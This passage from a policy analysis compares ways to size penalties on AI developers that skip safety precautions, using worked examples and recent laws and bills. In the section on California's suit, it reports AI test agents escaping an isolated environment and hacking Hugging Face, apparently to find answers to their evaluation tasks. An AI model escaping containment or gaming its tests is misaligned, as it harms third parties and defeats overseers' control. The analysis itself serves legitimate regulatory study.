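| Saved costs and one week's profit: $75m | $375m | $0 |

BEN counts only the saved costs. NEWMOA calls profits from the violation itself "wrongful profits", and the EPA calls them "illegal competitive advantage". The EPA wrote a white paper in 2003 on how to calculate them, and its Science Advisory Board responded in 2005. However, the EPA's *Enforcement Economic Models* states that none of the agency's models covers them.

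BEN would understate the developer's gain even more if the developer ran the test a year after release instead of skipping it. It would count only a year's interest on $10 million, or $800,000 at 8%. But the developer would still have launched early, and the public would have been exposed to an untested model for a year.

Sales figures and internal launch schedules could give a regulator some evidence of the profit from an early release. The regulator would also have to show when the developer would otherwise have launched the model, and how many customers would have waited for it or used the developer's older model. The profit can also depend on a rival's plans. OpenAI allegedly shortened the testing of GPT-4o to launch a day before Google, and nobody knows how much that one-day lead earned it.

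A higher valuation is the hardest gain to measure. If an early release added 1% to the $1.75 trillion valuation that SpaceX sought, its owners would gain $17.5 billion on paper, but investors change their minds for many reasons at once, so a regulator would struggle to isolate the release's effect. A valuation also reflects expected profits, so a regulator that charged for both would count some of the gain twice. Valuations are therefore probably best left out. An expert would have to estimate the profits from an early release in each case, so saved costs are the only gain a regulator could measure routinely.

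### Relabelling ordinary work as safety work

If the law bases the penalty on the difference between what a developer should have spent on safety and what it did spend, the developer can reduce the penalty by labelling more of its work as safety work. Suppose the law required $100 million and the developer spent $40 million. It gained $60 million, and if it has a one-in-five chance of being fined, the fine should be $300 million to offset that gain. If the developer relabels $30 million of ordinary training as safety work, the measured gain falls to $30 million and the fine to $150 million, a reduction of five dollars for each dollar relabelled.

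Some of these labels would be as hard to dispute as those under an exemption for safety training. Security staff, for example, protect the company's trade secrets as well as the public. A regulator can avoid much of the problem by estimating the cost of particular tasks, such as a named test or an isolated testing environment, instead of using the total safety budget. The EPA similarly estimates what a missing filter would have cost, regardless of how much the factory spent on the environment overall.

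Pricing tasks still lets the developer argue that a cheaper test would have satisfied the rule. If a court accepted a $2 million version of the $10 million test, the fine would fall from $50 million to $10 million. Rules that specify how thorough a test must be would make that argument harder.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California has asked a court to take away what a developer gained from neglecting safety. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026 over the July break-in at Hugging Face. City & State PA (2026) reported that OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable unreleased one. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment but reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production database. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes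 after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw.

California alleges that about 1,200 agents used a message board and that about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, taking roughly 17,600 actions. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) adds that, according to OpenAI, the agents were looking for answers to their evaluation tasks. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable. He alleges that OpenAI had removed or omitted safeguards from its experimental models and had missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. It has since told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than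 80 times during testing.

The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a doctrine that covers conduct endangering the community at large. The state wants:

- an order to end the alleged nuisance, known as abatement;
- an injunction requiring OpenAI to change its practices;
- restoration, which returns money to people who lost it, or disgorgement, which takes the profit even if nobody lost a matching sum;
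- civil penalties of $2,500 for each proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law;
- other equitable relief, a general term for court orders other than damages.

For the gain-based part, disgorgement, Bonta wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. Those profits will be difficult to identify because the agents were running on experimental models, so the state would have to connect the tests to products that OpenAI sold. Bonta blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. This suggests that the main gain was speed, which BEN would leave out.

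Saved costs would be easier to prove. After the incident, OpenAI announced that it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and using significantly more compute to monitor its models' written reasoning, according to San Jose Inside's *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026). The cost of these measures indicates how much the company saved by not taking them sooner. California alleges that agents were already misusing other organisations' systems in May. If the measures cost $200 million a year and OpenAI should have had them three months earlier, it would have saved about $50 million.

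Disgorging $50 million would deter only a developer that was certain to be caught. The civil penalties could add enough to deter developers that might escape detection, but their size depends on what counts as one violation.

| One violation is | Number alleged | Total penalty | Chance of paying needed to deter, with $50m disgorged |
|---|---|---|---|
| a loss of control in testing | 80 | $200,000 | 99.6% |
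| an agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $1.75m | 97% |
| an action in the attack | 17,600 | $44m | 53% |

A court could also count misleading statements to consumers, which might produce a much larger number. Florida made a similar combination of demands when it sued OpenAI in June. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state wants disgorgement, damages, an injunction and up to $10,000 per violation.

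OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that California appeared to be singling the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He told Boone that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with the attorney general. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

Four days before California sued OpenAI, several campaign groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites reports of thousands of incidents in which models acted without human control, and seeks an injunction. If OpenAI's rivals neglected the same precautions, OpenAI may have gained less of a lead over them, but it still saved the same costs. If the state sues only one of five developers that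 acted similarly, *p* is low and the penalty needs to be correspondingly higher.

The parties also disagree about how much OpenAI has disclosed. Bonta alleges that it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Disclosure matters for a gain-based penalty because the company holds the budgets and launch schedules needed to calculate it. American courts partly solve this problem in securities cases. Once the regulator shows a reasonable approximation of the illegal profit, the defendant must prove the figure wrong. An AI law could adopt the same rule to reduce what a developer gains by withholding its records.

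## Fixed sums and combined formulas

Calculating any of the penalties described so far requires measuring sales, training compute, damage or savings. A legislature can avoid this by setting a maximum in dollars in the law. California and New York, the first American states to regulate frontier developers, both did so. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), Illinois has since passed SB 315, which covers transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, as the other two laws do.

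California's SB 53 lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Large developers can face this penalty for failing to publish a required document, making a false statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report an incident, or breaking their own published safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, as passed in 2025, set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendment that Governor Hochul negotiated cut these to $1 million and $3 million.

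### What a fixed maximum can and cannot deter

A fixed maximum makes a case simpler to prove because the attorney general has to show only that the developer broke the rule. Nobody has to argue about whose turnover counts, where the final training run began or what a week's lead was worth. Developers also know the most they can lose for each violation. Politicians can bargain over a dollar figure without redrafting the law, as New York's tenfold cut shows.

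The drawback of a fixed sum is that it doesn't grow with the developer's revenue. SB 53's penalties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million, so $1 million is at most 0.2% of a covered company's yearly revenue. Anthropic takes in $1 million in under eight minutes at the $17 billion a quarter that Fortune reported.

A developer's size alone would not matter if the penalty exceeded the gain from a violation. If a developer has a one-in-five chance of paying a $1 million penalty, its expected cost is $200,000. That is enough to make it publish a document or report a minor incident, but not enough to make it run the $10 million test. If the developer had promised the test in its safety framework, skipping it would break SB 53 but still leave the developer $9.8 million ahead on average, or $9 million ahead if detection were certain.

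Inflation also slowly erodes a fixed sum. Federal agencies must adjust most civil penalties for inflation every year, but that would hardly help a fixed penalty keep up with AI companies' revenue. Anthropic's quarterly revenue, for example, grew about twelvefold in a year.

### Counting by the day, the model or the user

A maximum per violation becomes a variable penalty if a court can find many violations. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, has the clearest rule for this, treating each day of a continuing violation as a separate one. The table shows the maximum after 30 days of a first violation, assuming courts in California and New York would count it once.

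| Penalty clause | Maximum | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1m per violation | $1m |
| RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | $10m, then $30m | $10m |
| RAISE Act, as amended | $1m, then $3m | $1m |
| FRONTIER Act, most duties | $1m per violation per day | $30m |
| FRONTIER Act, failing to register | $10,000 per day | $300,000 |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order | $10m per violation per day | $300m |

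At $1 million a day, the developer that skipped the $10 million test would have to be in violation for more than 50 days before its expected penalty exceeded its saving. The number of days in violation depends on how the duty is worded. A developer arguably breaks a duty to test before release only once, on release day, but it breaks a duty to follow its safety framework every day that the untested model stays online. After a year, the maximum penalty would be $1 million under the first duty and $365 million under the second.

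Daily counting gives a company that is already in violation a reason to stop, which a single sum does not. But it is a weak deterrent to short delays. The developer of Anthropic's size in the earlier example made an extra $65 million by releasing its model a week early. If it then ran the test a week late, it would owe at most $7 million.

Counting violations by model raises the penalty for developers with many products. If a New York court found that a developer had skipped the same duty for four models, and treated the last three as later violations, the maximum would be $1 million plus three times $3 million, or $10 million. The developer could reduce that by presenting several versions as one model. Counting every version separately would prevent this, but it would also raise the potential penalty each time the developer released a safety fix.

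Under consumer law, a small sum per violation can add up to a large penalty. California sued Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of its pelvic mesh implants, and in 2022 an appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million. The trial judge had charged $1,250 for each misleading communication, half the legal maximum, and the appeals court upheld more than 240,000 violations. At the same rate, a false safety statement sent to a million chatbot users could cost $1.25 billion.

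A per-user penalty grows with the number of customers, much as a share of revenue does, except that it also counts people who use a free model. But the number of users is a poor measure of the worst dangers, because only one user matters when a model helps someone build a weapon, and a model that a laboratory keeps to itself has no customers.

Courts may also object to the total. The marketing company ViSalus faced a $925 million award, $500 for each of about 1.85 million automated calls. In 2022 a federal appeals court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether the total was so large that it violated the Constitution. A developer facing a multiplied fine therefore loses some of the predictability that made a fixed sum attractive.

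### The federal bills of late 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three substantial frontier AI bills that were before Congress by early December 2026: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, a draft of the SAFE AI Act from three House members, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so a developer might owe state penalties on top of federal ones. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports.

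That July text uses revenue and spending to decide which developers have which duties, but not to set the fine. A "large" developer took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. The definition of spending includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, so it avoids New York's old problem of deciding which training run was final.

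But a developer has to meet both tests to count as "large". A laboratory that has spent $20 billion and sold nothing does not, so it needs no safety framework or outside audit, though it must still report serious incidents. The fixed fine could penalize this laboratory where a share of revenue could not, but not for skipping the most important precautions, because the laboratory has no duty to take them.

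The July text also has a gap for very large developers. They must hire a licensed auditor, who recommends corrections, and then tell the auditor and the government how they will respond. Lying in that response can bring a fine of $1 million a day. But the bill lists no fine for a developer that truthfully says it won't make a correction, unless its own framework or another rule required it. If the auditor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can stop the model.

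The SAFE AI Act would use both fines and damages. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes civil penalties and emergency powers but gives no amount for the penalties. Hashim and his co-authors consider the Act the strongest of the three bills. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Developers would also be liable when their models take unintended actions that hurt third parties, so harm would be a second base alongside the civil penalty. Most measures would start only after 18 months, but the power to halt a model would apply almost immediately.

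Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The act relies on permission more than the other bills do. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. Licensing raises the chance of detection, since a developer can hardly launch a popular product in secret, but outsiders may not notice a model that a company uses only for its own research.

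### Blocking a model in place of a fine

When the government blocks a model, the developer loses the profit it would have earned from that model. This loss depends on current sales rather than last year's, and the government doesn't have to calculate it.

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it. Anthropic takes in about $185 million a day. If a company of that size earned a tenth of its sales from the suspended model, and half of that was profit, a 45-day suspension would cost it about $416 million, or less if customers switched to its older models. The general fine for the same 45 days would be at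 most $45 million.

A developer that expected to lose $416 million from a suspension would run the $10 million test if skipping it raised the chance of a suspension by more than about 2.4 percentage points. But the test might also produce the evidence that gets the model blocked, which gives the developer a reason not to run it. The bill addresses this for very large developers by giving an auditor access to their records and systems and requiring the auditor to report to the government at least every six months. The evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would have the same effect.

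The orders would be hard to evade by the methods that reduce a fine. They bind affiliates and successors, so a developer could not escape an order by moving the model to a new company. Unless an order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, including distilled models.

The fine for defying an order is up to $10 million per violation per day. In the example, the maximum is slightly more than the $9.2 million daily profit from the blocked model. If the model accounted for half of the company's sales, the daily profit would be about $46 million and the fine alone would be too small to offset it. The government could also obtain an injunction, and anyone who wilfully defied the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

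Still, a suspension can't replace fines altogether. The Secretary must lift it once the danger has passed, even if the developer caused the danger by ignoring the rules. It does nothing about violations that create no imminent risk, such as a late report, and it takes a useful product away from customers who did nothing wrong.

### The higher of two sums

The EU's AI Act caps fines at the higher of a fixed sum and a share of turnover, which corrects the main weakness of each. The share lets the cap grow with the company, and the fixed sum keeps it above zero for a company without sales. But Article 101's fixed sum of €15 million is too low to make a laboratory without sales run the €10 million test if it has only a one-in-five chance of being fined for skipping it. The fixed sum would have to be above €50 million for the expected fine to exceed the cost of the test.

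Article 99, the AI Act's clause on AI systems, reverses the rule for small and medium-sized companies, capping their fines at the *lower* of the two sums. EU law puts a company in this group if it has fewer than 250 staff and, among other conditions, no more than €50 million in turnover or €43 million in assets. A laboratory with 200 researchers, billions of euros' worth of chips and no sales could qualify, and its maximum fine under Article 99 would then be zero. Legislators meant to protect ordinary start-ups, but headcount and turnover are poor indicators of whether an AI company is harmless.

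A law could add a share of compute cost as a third alternative, which would raise the cap for a laboratory that has trained a large model but sold nothing. But because adding an alternative can only raise a cap, this would not help when a diversified company's total revenue already makes the maximum too high.

Australia has gone further than the EU in combining bases. Since late 2022, its maximum privacy penalty for a company has been A$50 million or three times the benefit from the violation, whichever is greater. If a court cannot determine the benefit, the maximum is the greater of A$50 million and 30% of the company's adjusted turnover during the violation. Adjusted turnover covers sales connected with Australia, including those of related companies.

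Gain-based penalties are hard to set because the offender holds the records, a problem the turnover alternative solves by giving the offender a reason to produce them. For example, a developer might have A$1 billion of Australian sales during the violation and gain A$75 million by skipping a test. If the court can establish the gain, the maximum penalty is A$225 million. If the developer's records are too poor for that, the maximum rises to A$300 million, so the developer benefits from producing good records. A company with few Australian sales has the opposite incentive and may prefer to keep its gain obscure.

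### Twice the gain or twice the loss

American criminal law has a general rule of this kind. Under section 3571(d) of the federal criminal code, a court may fine an offender up to twice the gross gain from the crime or twice the gross loss to others, whichever is greater. The normal maximum for a company convicted of a felony is $500,000, so the rule can allow much larger fines in large cases. Savings count as gains, and the commentary to the federal sentencing guidelines gives the example of money a company saves by not testing a product as required.

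Because the maximum fine is twice the gain or twice the loss, whichever is greater, a profitable crime can bring a large fine even if it hurts no one. So can a violation that saved little money but caused a large loss. A developer that saved $10 million and caused a $400 million blackout would face a maximum of $800 million, compared with $20 million without the blackout.

The number two is arbitrary, though. If the fine is *k* times the gain *g*, the expected fine exceeds the gain when

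*p* × *k* × *g* > *g*, or *p* > 1 / *k*.

A penalty of twice the gain therefore deters only offenders who have a better than even chance of paying it. The civil penalty for insider trading, up to three times the profit made or the loss avoided, lowers that threshold to one in three. For the one-in-five chance in the running example, the multiplier would have to be above five.

The rule also has limits that would matter for AI. It covers financial losses, so it would undervalue a disaster whose main harm was loss of life. A court can't use it if working out the gain or loss would unduly complicate or prolong sentencing, and working out the profit from an early release could easily do that. It also applies only to crimes, and skipping a safety test is normally a civil violation at most.

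The July text of the FRONTIER Act sets a criminal fine of up to $1 million per violation for wilfully defying an emergency order. In practice, the maximum depends on the developer's gain, because the federal criminal code allows a fine of twice the gain where that is larger, unless the newer law expressly rules it out, and the July text does not. A developer that kept a blocked model running for 30 days, at a profit of $46 million a day, would gain $1.38 billion and could face a fine of $2.76 billion.

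### A second penalty when somebody gets hurt

SB 1047 used harm to trigger a penalty and compute cost to set its maximum, so a court would not have to put a value on the harm. But under this design a developer pays nothing for a reckless act that happens to cause no harm, and the maximum is the same for a small injury as for a blackout.

A law could instead charge one sum, *F*₁, for the violation itself and add a second, *F*₂, if the violation causes harm. If harm follows a fraction *h* of violations, and the developer's chance of paying is *p* in either case, the pair deters when

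*p* × (*F*₁ + *h* × *F*₂) > *c*.

If *c* is $10 million, *p* is one in five and *h* is one in ten, *F*₁ plus a tenth of *F*₂ must exceed $50 million. If *F*₁ is SB 53's $1 million, *F*₂ must exceed $490 million. Raising *F*₁ to $30 million reduces the required *F*₂ to $200 million, which a developer is more likely to have. In practice, an injury also makes discovery more likely, so somewhat smaller sums might be enough.

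The two sums give developers a new reason to hide injuries. A $1 million fine for failing to report would not deter a developer that could avoid a $490 million penalty by keeping quiet. A law with a large second penalty therefore needs an equally large penalty for concealment, or a substantial discount for companies that report promptly.

### Fines paid in shares

In a 1981 article in the *Michigan Law Review*, Columbia law professor John Coffee proposed a different way to collect large penalties. He was concerned about what he called the deterrence trap. If a company with $10 million in wealth can gain $1 million from a crime, and has less than a one in ten chance of getting caught, the fine needed to deter it is more than the company owns.

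Coffee suggested that the company should pay by issuing new shares to a fund for crime victims, which could later sell them. Let the company be worth *V* and have *N* shares. To hand over shares worth *F*, it must issue *M* new ones such that

*M* / (*N* + *M*) × *V* = *F*, or *M* = *N* × *F* / (*V* − *F*).

A developer worth $10 billion with 100 million shares would pay a $2 billion fine by issuing 25 million new shares to the fund. The fund would own a fifth of the company, and the existing owners' share of the profits would fall by a fifth.

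The base here is in effect the company's market value, which includes the profits that investors expect. That suits a laboratory that has no sales but is expected to make large profits. Investors valued the start-up Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion in 2025, when it had no product. Shares equal to 1% of the company would have been worth about $320 million, more than 15 times the fixed maximum in Article 101. If the law set the fine as a percentage of the company's shares, nobody would have to agree on a valuation.

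A fine in shares also doesn't use the developer's cash, so the developer doesn't have to dismiss safety staff or close a data centre to pay it. Coffee expected managers to take such a fine seriously because it would dilute their own shares and options, and because a large block of shares for sale might attract a hostile buyer. Dilution is especially relevant to AI laboratories, which pay much of their staff in equity, but a hostile takeover is less of a threat where founders hold special voting shares.

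An equity fine still can't take more than the company is worth. After a $50 billion disaster, investors might value the developer at nothing, leaving the victims' fund with worthless shares. The fine therefore works better for violations and near misses than for catastrophes. It is also unclear which company should issue the shares when the developer is a subsidiary. Shares in xAI would have no market price of their own, and shares in SpaceX would mostly represent its satellite and rocket businesses. An American court would have even more trouble making a privately owned Chinese developer issue shares.

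## One violation priced under each base

Depending on the base, the penalty for the same conduct can be too small to notice or many times larger than necessary. In an invented case, three developers are each about to release a model, and each can save $50 million by skipping a precaution. Skipping it adds five percentage points to the chance of an accident that would do $2 billion of harm, so the precaution prevents $100 million of expected harm and is worth taking. The regulator has a one-in-five chance of detecting and penalising a breach, whether or not an accident follows.

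| Developer | Yearly revenue | Compute cost of the training run | Assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 billion | $1 billion | Enough to pay any penalty |
| B | None | $500 million | $600 million |
| C | $400 billion, mostly from other businesses | $1 billion | Enough to pay any penalty |

The revenues of A and C are realistic. OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year in August 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Alphabet's chief executive, Pichai, said in the *Q4 earnings call* that the company's revenue passed $400 billion in 2025. The training costs are probably low for the largest developers. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the cost of A's whole training run would equal about nine days of that spending.

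### What each developer would owe

Each cell below gives the largest possible penalty, followed by the expected penalty. A developer takes the precaution only if the expected penalty exceeds the $50 million saved by skipping it. The damages row assumes strict liability and that victims can always trace the harm to the model.

| Penalty | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% of turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | $1.2bn / $240m | €15m / €3m | $12bn / $2.4bn |
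| 10% of compute cost | $100m / $20m | $50m / $10m | $100m / $20m |
| 30% of compute cost | $300m / $60m | $150m / $30m | $300m / $60m |
| Fixed sum of $1m | $1m / $0.2m | $1m / $0.2m | $1m / $0.2m |
| Full damages | $2bn / $100m | $600m / $30m | $2bn / $100m |
| Five times the saving | $250m / $50m | $250m / $50m | $250m / $50m |

The EU's turnover cap deters A. At a 3% rate, the maximum fine outweighs the saving once a developer's revenue exceeds about $8.3 billion, and A's revenue is almost five times that. Accounting choices would therefore not change A's decision, although they do differ between developers. You and Bye note that OpenAI counts only its own share of sales made through cloud platforms, while Anthropic counts the full price.

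C faces an expected penalty 48 times what it saves and 24 times the harm it might do. Most of that penalty comes from businesses that have nothing to do with the model. Alphabet's YouTube, for instance, brings in more than $60 billion a year, which would add $360 million to the expected penalty at these rates. If the rule is clear and the regulator makes no mistakes, C takes the precaution and never pays the penalty. But if the regulator wrongly fined 1% of the developers that obeyed, C would expect to lose $120 million even though it obeyed. C would also spend $2 billion to prevent the same $100 million of harm if a badly drafted rule required it.

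B's model is just as dangerous as the others, yet B keeps nearly all of the $50 million. Even if B were certain to be fined, it would pay only €15 million.

SB 1047's 10% rate for a first violation deters nobody. The 30% rate for later violations deters A and C, because each one's expected penalty is $10 million more than it would save by skipping the precaution. If A faces the same choice for one model after another, it will skip the precaution until the state first catches it. With a one-in-five chance of being caught each time, that takes five models on average, over which A saves $250 million and pays $100 million.

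The bill's compute penalty, however, would have required harm or an imminent threat to public safety. If the penalty applied only when the accident happened, the 10% rate would add $5 million to A's expected cost, on top of $100 million in expected damages. It would add nothing to B's expected cost, because B would already have lost everything it owns to damages.

The size of the penalty also depends on which compute the law counts. Of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024, only about 10% went to final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. If the same proportion held for the three developers and the law counted all research and development compute, the base would be $10 billion for A and C and $5 billion for B. A 10% penalty would then have an expected cost of $200 million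 for A and C and $100 million for B, enough to deter all three. B could only just afford its $500 million fine. But this base would include work on other models, so a developer with a large research programme would pay more for a violation involving any one model.

A fixed sum of $1 million is 250 times too small. Three states now use roughly that amount. Illinois allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California's penalty would not apply to B at all, because it covers only developers with revenue above $500 million. The legislature acknowledged in the law's text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that more legislation may then be needed.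 From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to change the definition of a large developer to cover "well-resourced" ones, which would seem to include a laboratory that can spend $500 million on one training run.

Damages come closest to the right price for A and C, whose expected payment equals the expected harm. B can lose only $600 million of the $2 billion, so it expects to pay $30 million and skips the $50 million precaution. If B still had that $50 million when the victims sued, they could take it too, but B's expected loss would rise only to $32.5 million.

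A penalty based on the saving is the same for all three developers, and B can afford it. At exactly $250 million, however, a developer that skips the precaution breaks even on average. If the regulator underestimates the saving by 10%, at $45 million, it sets the fine at $225 million. The expected penalty is then $45 million, and each developer gains an average of $5 million by skipping the precaution. To offset that error, the regulator would have to add more than 11% to its estimate.

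The regulator could also base the fine on expected harm. Dividing $100 million by one fifth gives $500 million, which B can still pay. This base leaves far more room for error, which is the advantage Polinsky and Shavell claim for it. The regulator could underestimate the harm by 49% and still deter all three developers. But it would have to estimate the probability of an accident that had not happened.

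### Changing the chance of detection

The one-in-five chance is a guess. The next table shows how likely detection must be before each penalty outweighs the $50 million saving, assuming the regulator always charges the maximum.

| Penalty for the breach | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% of turnover or €15m | 4.2% | Never enough | 0.4% |
| 10% of compute cost | 50% | Never enough | 50% |
| 30% of compute cost | 16.7% | 33.3% | 16.7% |
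| Fixed sum of $1m | Never enough | Never enough | Never enough |
| Fine of $250m | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Suppose the regulator catches only one breach in ten. A fine of 3% of turnover still deters A and C, with expected penalties of $120 million and $1.2 billion. The 30% compute penalty now deters nobody, and neither does the $250 million fine, because the regulator set that amount assuming a higher chance of detection.

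A regulator that knew the true chance of detection could double the gain-based fine to $500 million and deter all three developers again. It could keep raising the fine as detection became less likely, until the chance fell to about 8.3% and the required fine reached B's entire $600 million. Below that chance, no fine could deter B. A turnover-based fine would still deter A until the chance fell to 4.2%, and C until it fell to about 0.42%.

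Better detection would improve the compute penalty most. Once the regulator catches more than one breach in three, a penalty of 30% of compute cost deters all three developers, while 3% of turnover still does not deter B. The compute penalty is also much less excessive for C. With a 40% chance of detection, C would expect to pay $120 million under the compute penalty and $4.8 billion under the turnover penalty.

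Outside audits are one way to catch more breaches. Illinois is the only one of the three states to require them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and the requirement starts in 2028. But even if auditors found every breach, a developer would gain $49 million by skipping the precaution and paying Illinois's maximum penalty for a first violation. Audits would be far more useful with a penalty of 30% of compute cost, because they might raise the chance of detection above the one in three needed to deter B.

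### Changing the chance of attribution

Damages depend on whether victims can trace the harm to the model and win in court. If they manage this in a fraction *a* of accidents, A and C each expect to pay

*a* × 5% × $2 billion = *a* × $100 million.

Damages therefore deter A and C only if *a* is above 50%. If *a* is 30%, for example, expected damages are only $30 million, and A and C skip the precaution. The 30% compute penalty costs them $60 million in expectation even if nobody ever traces an accident, so they expect to pay less under damages whenever *a* is below 60%.

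Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier can make up for the accidents that go untraced. If victims succeed in 30% of cases, A and C should pay about $6.7 billion in each successful case, which brings the expected payment back to $100 million. American courts might limit punitive damages to the amount of the compensation, making the total $4 billion. A and C would then expect to pay $60 million, which is still enough to deter them. With that limit, damages deter A and C as long as victims succeed in more than a quarter of cases.

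None of this affects B, because it loses $600 million whether the court awards $2 billion or $6.7 billion. If victims succeed in only 30% of cases, B's expected loss falls to $9 million.

A law can also try to raise *a* directly. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to ensure that harmful actions by their models could be "accurately and reliably attributed to them" (quoted from AGORA's copy). That duty would have made damages more effective against A and C. But a developer expecting to owe $2 billion has a strong reason to do as little tracing as the law allows.

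### Changing B's assets

How much B owns determines which penalties can deter it.

| B's assets | Fine of five times the saving, plus a small margin | Full damages |
|---|---|---|
| Under $250 million | Too small | Too small |
| $250 million to $1 billion | Deters | Too small |
| Over $1 billion | Deters | Deters |

In the middle band, a fine for the breach is better than damages because the chance of paying the fine is one in five, compared with one in twenty for the extra damages. B can move itself into the bottom band by paying its shareholders $400 million before releasing the model, which would leave it with $200 million. A one-in-five chance of losing all of that is an expected loss of $40 million, so B would skip the precaution.

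The turnover and compute penalties fail to deter B because their bases are too small, and having more money would not enlarge them. If B had $10 billion from investors and no sales, its maximum fine under the AI Act would still be €15 million, and 30% of its compute cost would still be $150 million.

A legislature could require B to hold at least $1 billion before releasing the model. B would then take the precaution if it faced full damages. But it would still count any remaining risk of a $2 billion accident at half its true cost, so it might release a model that does more harm than good. A $2 billion minimum would also correct that, but it would exclude many more laboratories.

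Switching from strict liability to negligence might deter B without making it richer. Suppose the precaution cuts the chance of an accident from 10% to 5%. Under strict liability, it saves B only 5% × $600 million, or $30 million. Under negligence, it would save B the full 10% × $600 million, or $60 million, so B would take it. This works as long as the risk remaining after the precaution is above about 3.3%, assuming victims can always prove carelessness. If they could do so in fewer than five cases out of six, B's expected loss in this example would fall below $50 million.

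### What the case leaves out

Regulators rarely charge the maximum. The European Commission would have to impose more than 21% of its maximum fine to deter A, but just over 2% to deter C. If the Commission started at 10 to 20% of the maximum, as data protection authorities do for a medium infringement, A would expect to pay $24 million to $48 million and would skip the precaution. C would still face an expected penalty of at least $240 million. The text of Article 101 published by the Commission also requires it to consider what a developer has promised in a code of practice when setting the fine. The 30% compute penalty leaves even less room for leniency, because it stops deterring A and C if a court charges less than 83% of the maximum.

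Rapid growth also narrows the gap between the maximum fine and the fine needed to deter A. OpenAI's annualized revenue was $13 billion in August 2025, a third of what it was a year later. If A's fine were based on a year in which it earned $13 billion, the maximum would be $390 million, and the Commission would have to impose about 64% of that to deter A.

Reputation could matter more than any of the fines. In the earlier study of data protection penalties, listed companies lost about 1% of their market value on average when a fine became public. For a developer worth $500 billion, that would be $5 billion, or an expected loss of $1 billion at a one-in-five chance. It is doubtful that the average applies to companies this large, but even a twentieth of the effect would offset the saving. B has no share price, but it needs investors. If a fine lowered its value at the next funding round by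 more than about $230 million, the expected loss plus the €3 million would be enough to deter it. That drop is less than 5% of the value of a laboratory worth $5 billion.

An order to withdraw the model would cost A more than it would cost B. Suppose the model brings in a tenth of A's revenue and half of that is profit. A 45-day suspension, the longest preliminary order in the July text of the FRONTIER Act, would cost A about $247 million. If every penalised breach also led to such an order, the expected loss would be $49 million, almost equal to the saving. Even the 10% compute penalty, added to that loss, would then deter A. B has no sales to lose, so a suspension would hurt it mainly by delaying its launch.

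Competition to release first has the opposite effect, because the precaution may delay the release as well as cost money. A's revenue is about $770 million a week. If a week's delay costs it a tenth of that in sales, and half of those sales are profit, skipping the precaution is worth another $38 million, or $88 million in all. The 30% compute penalty then no longer deters A, and a gain-based fine would have to exceed $440 million. Damages still deter A if the delay is one week, but not two. The turnover penalty, which looked excessive at nearly five times the saving, still deters A until the delay reaches about five weeks.
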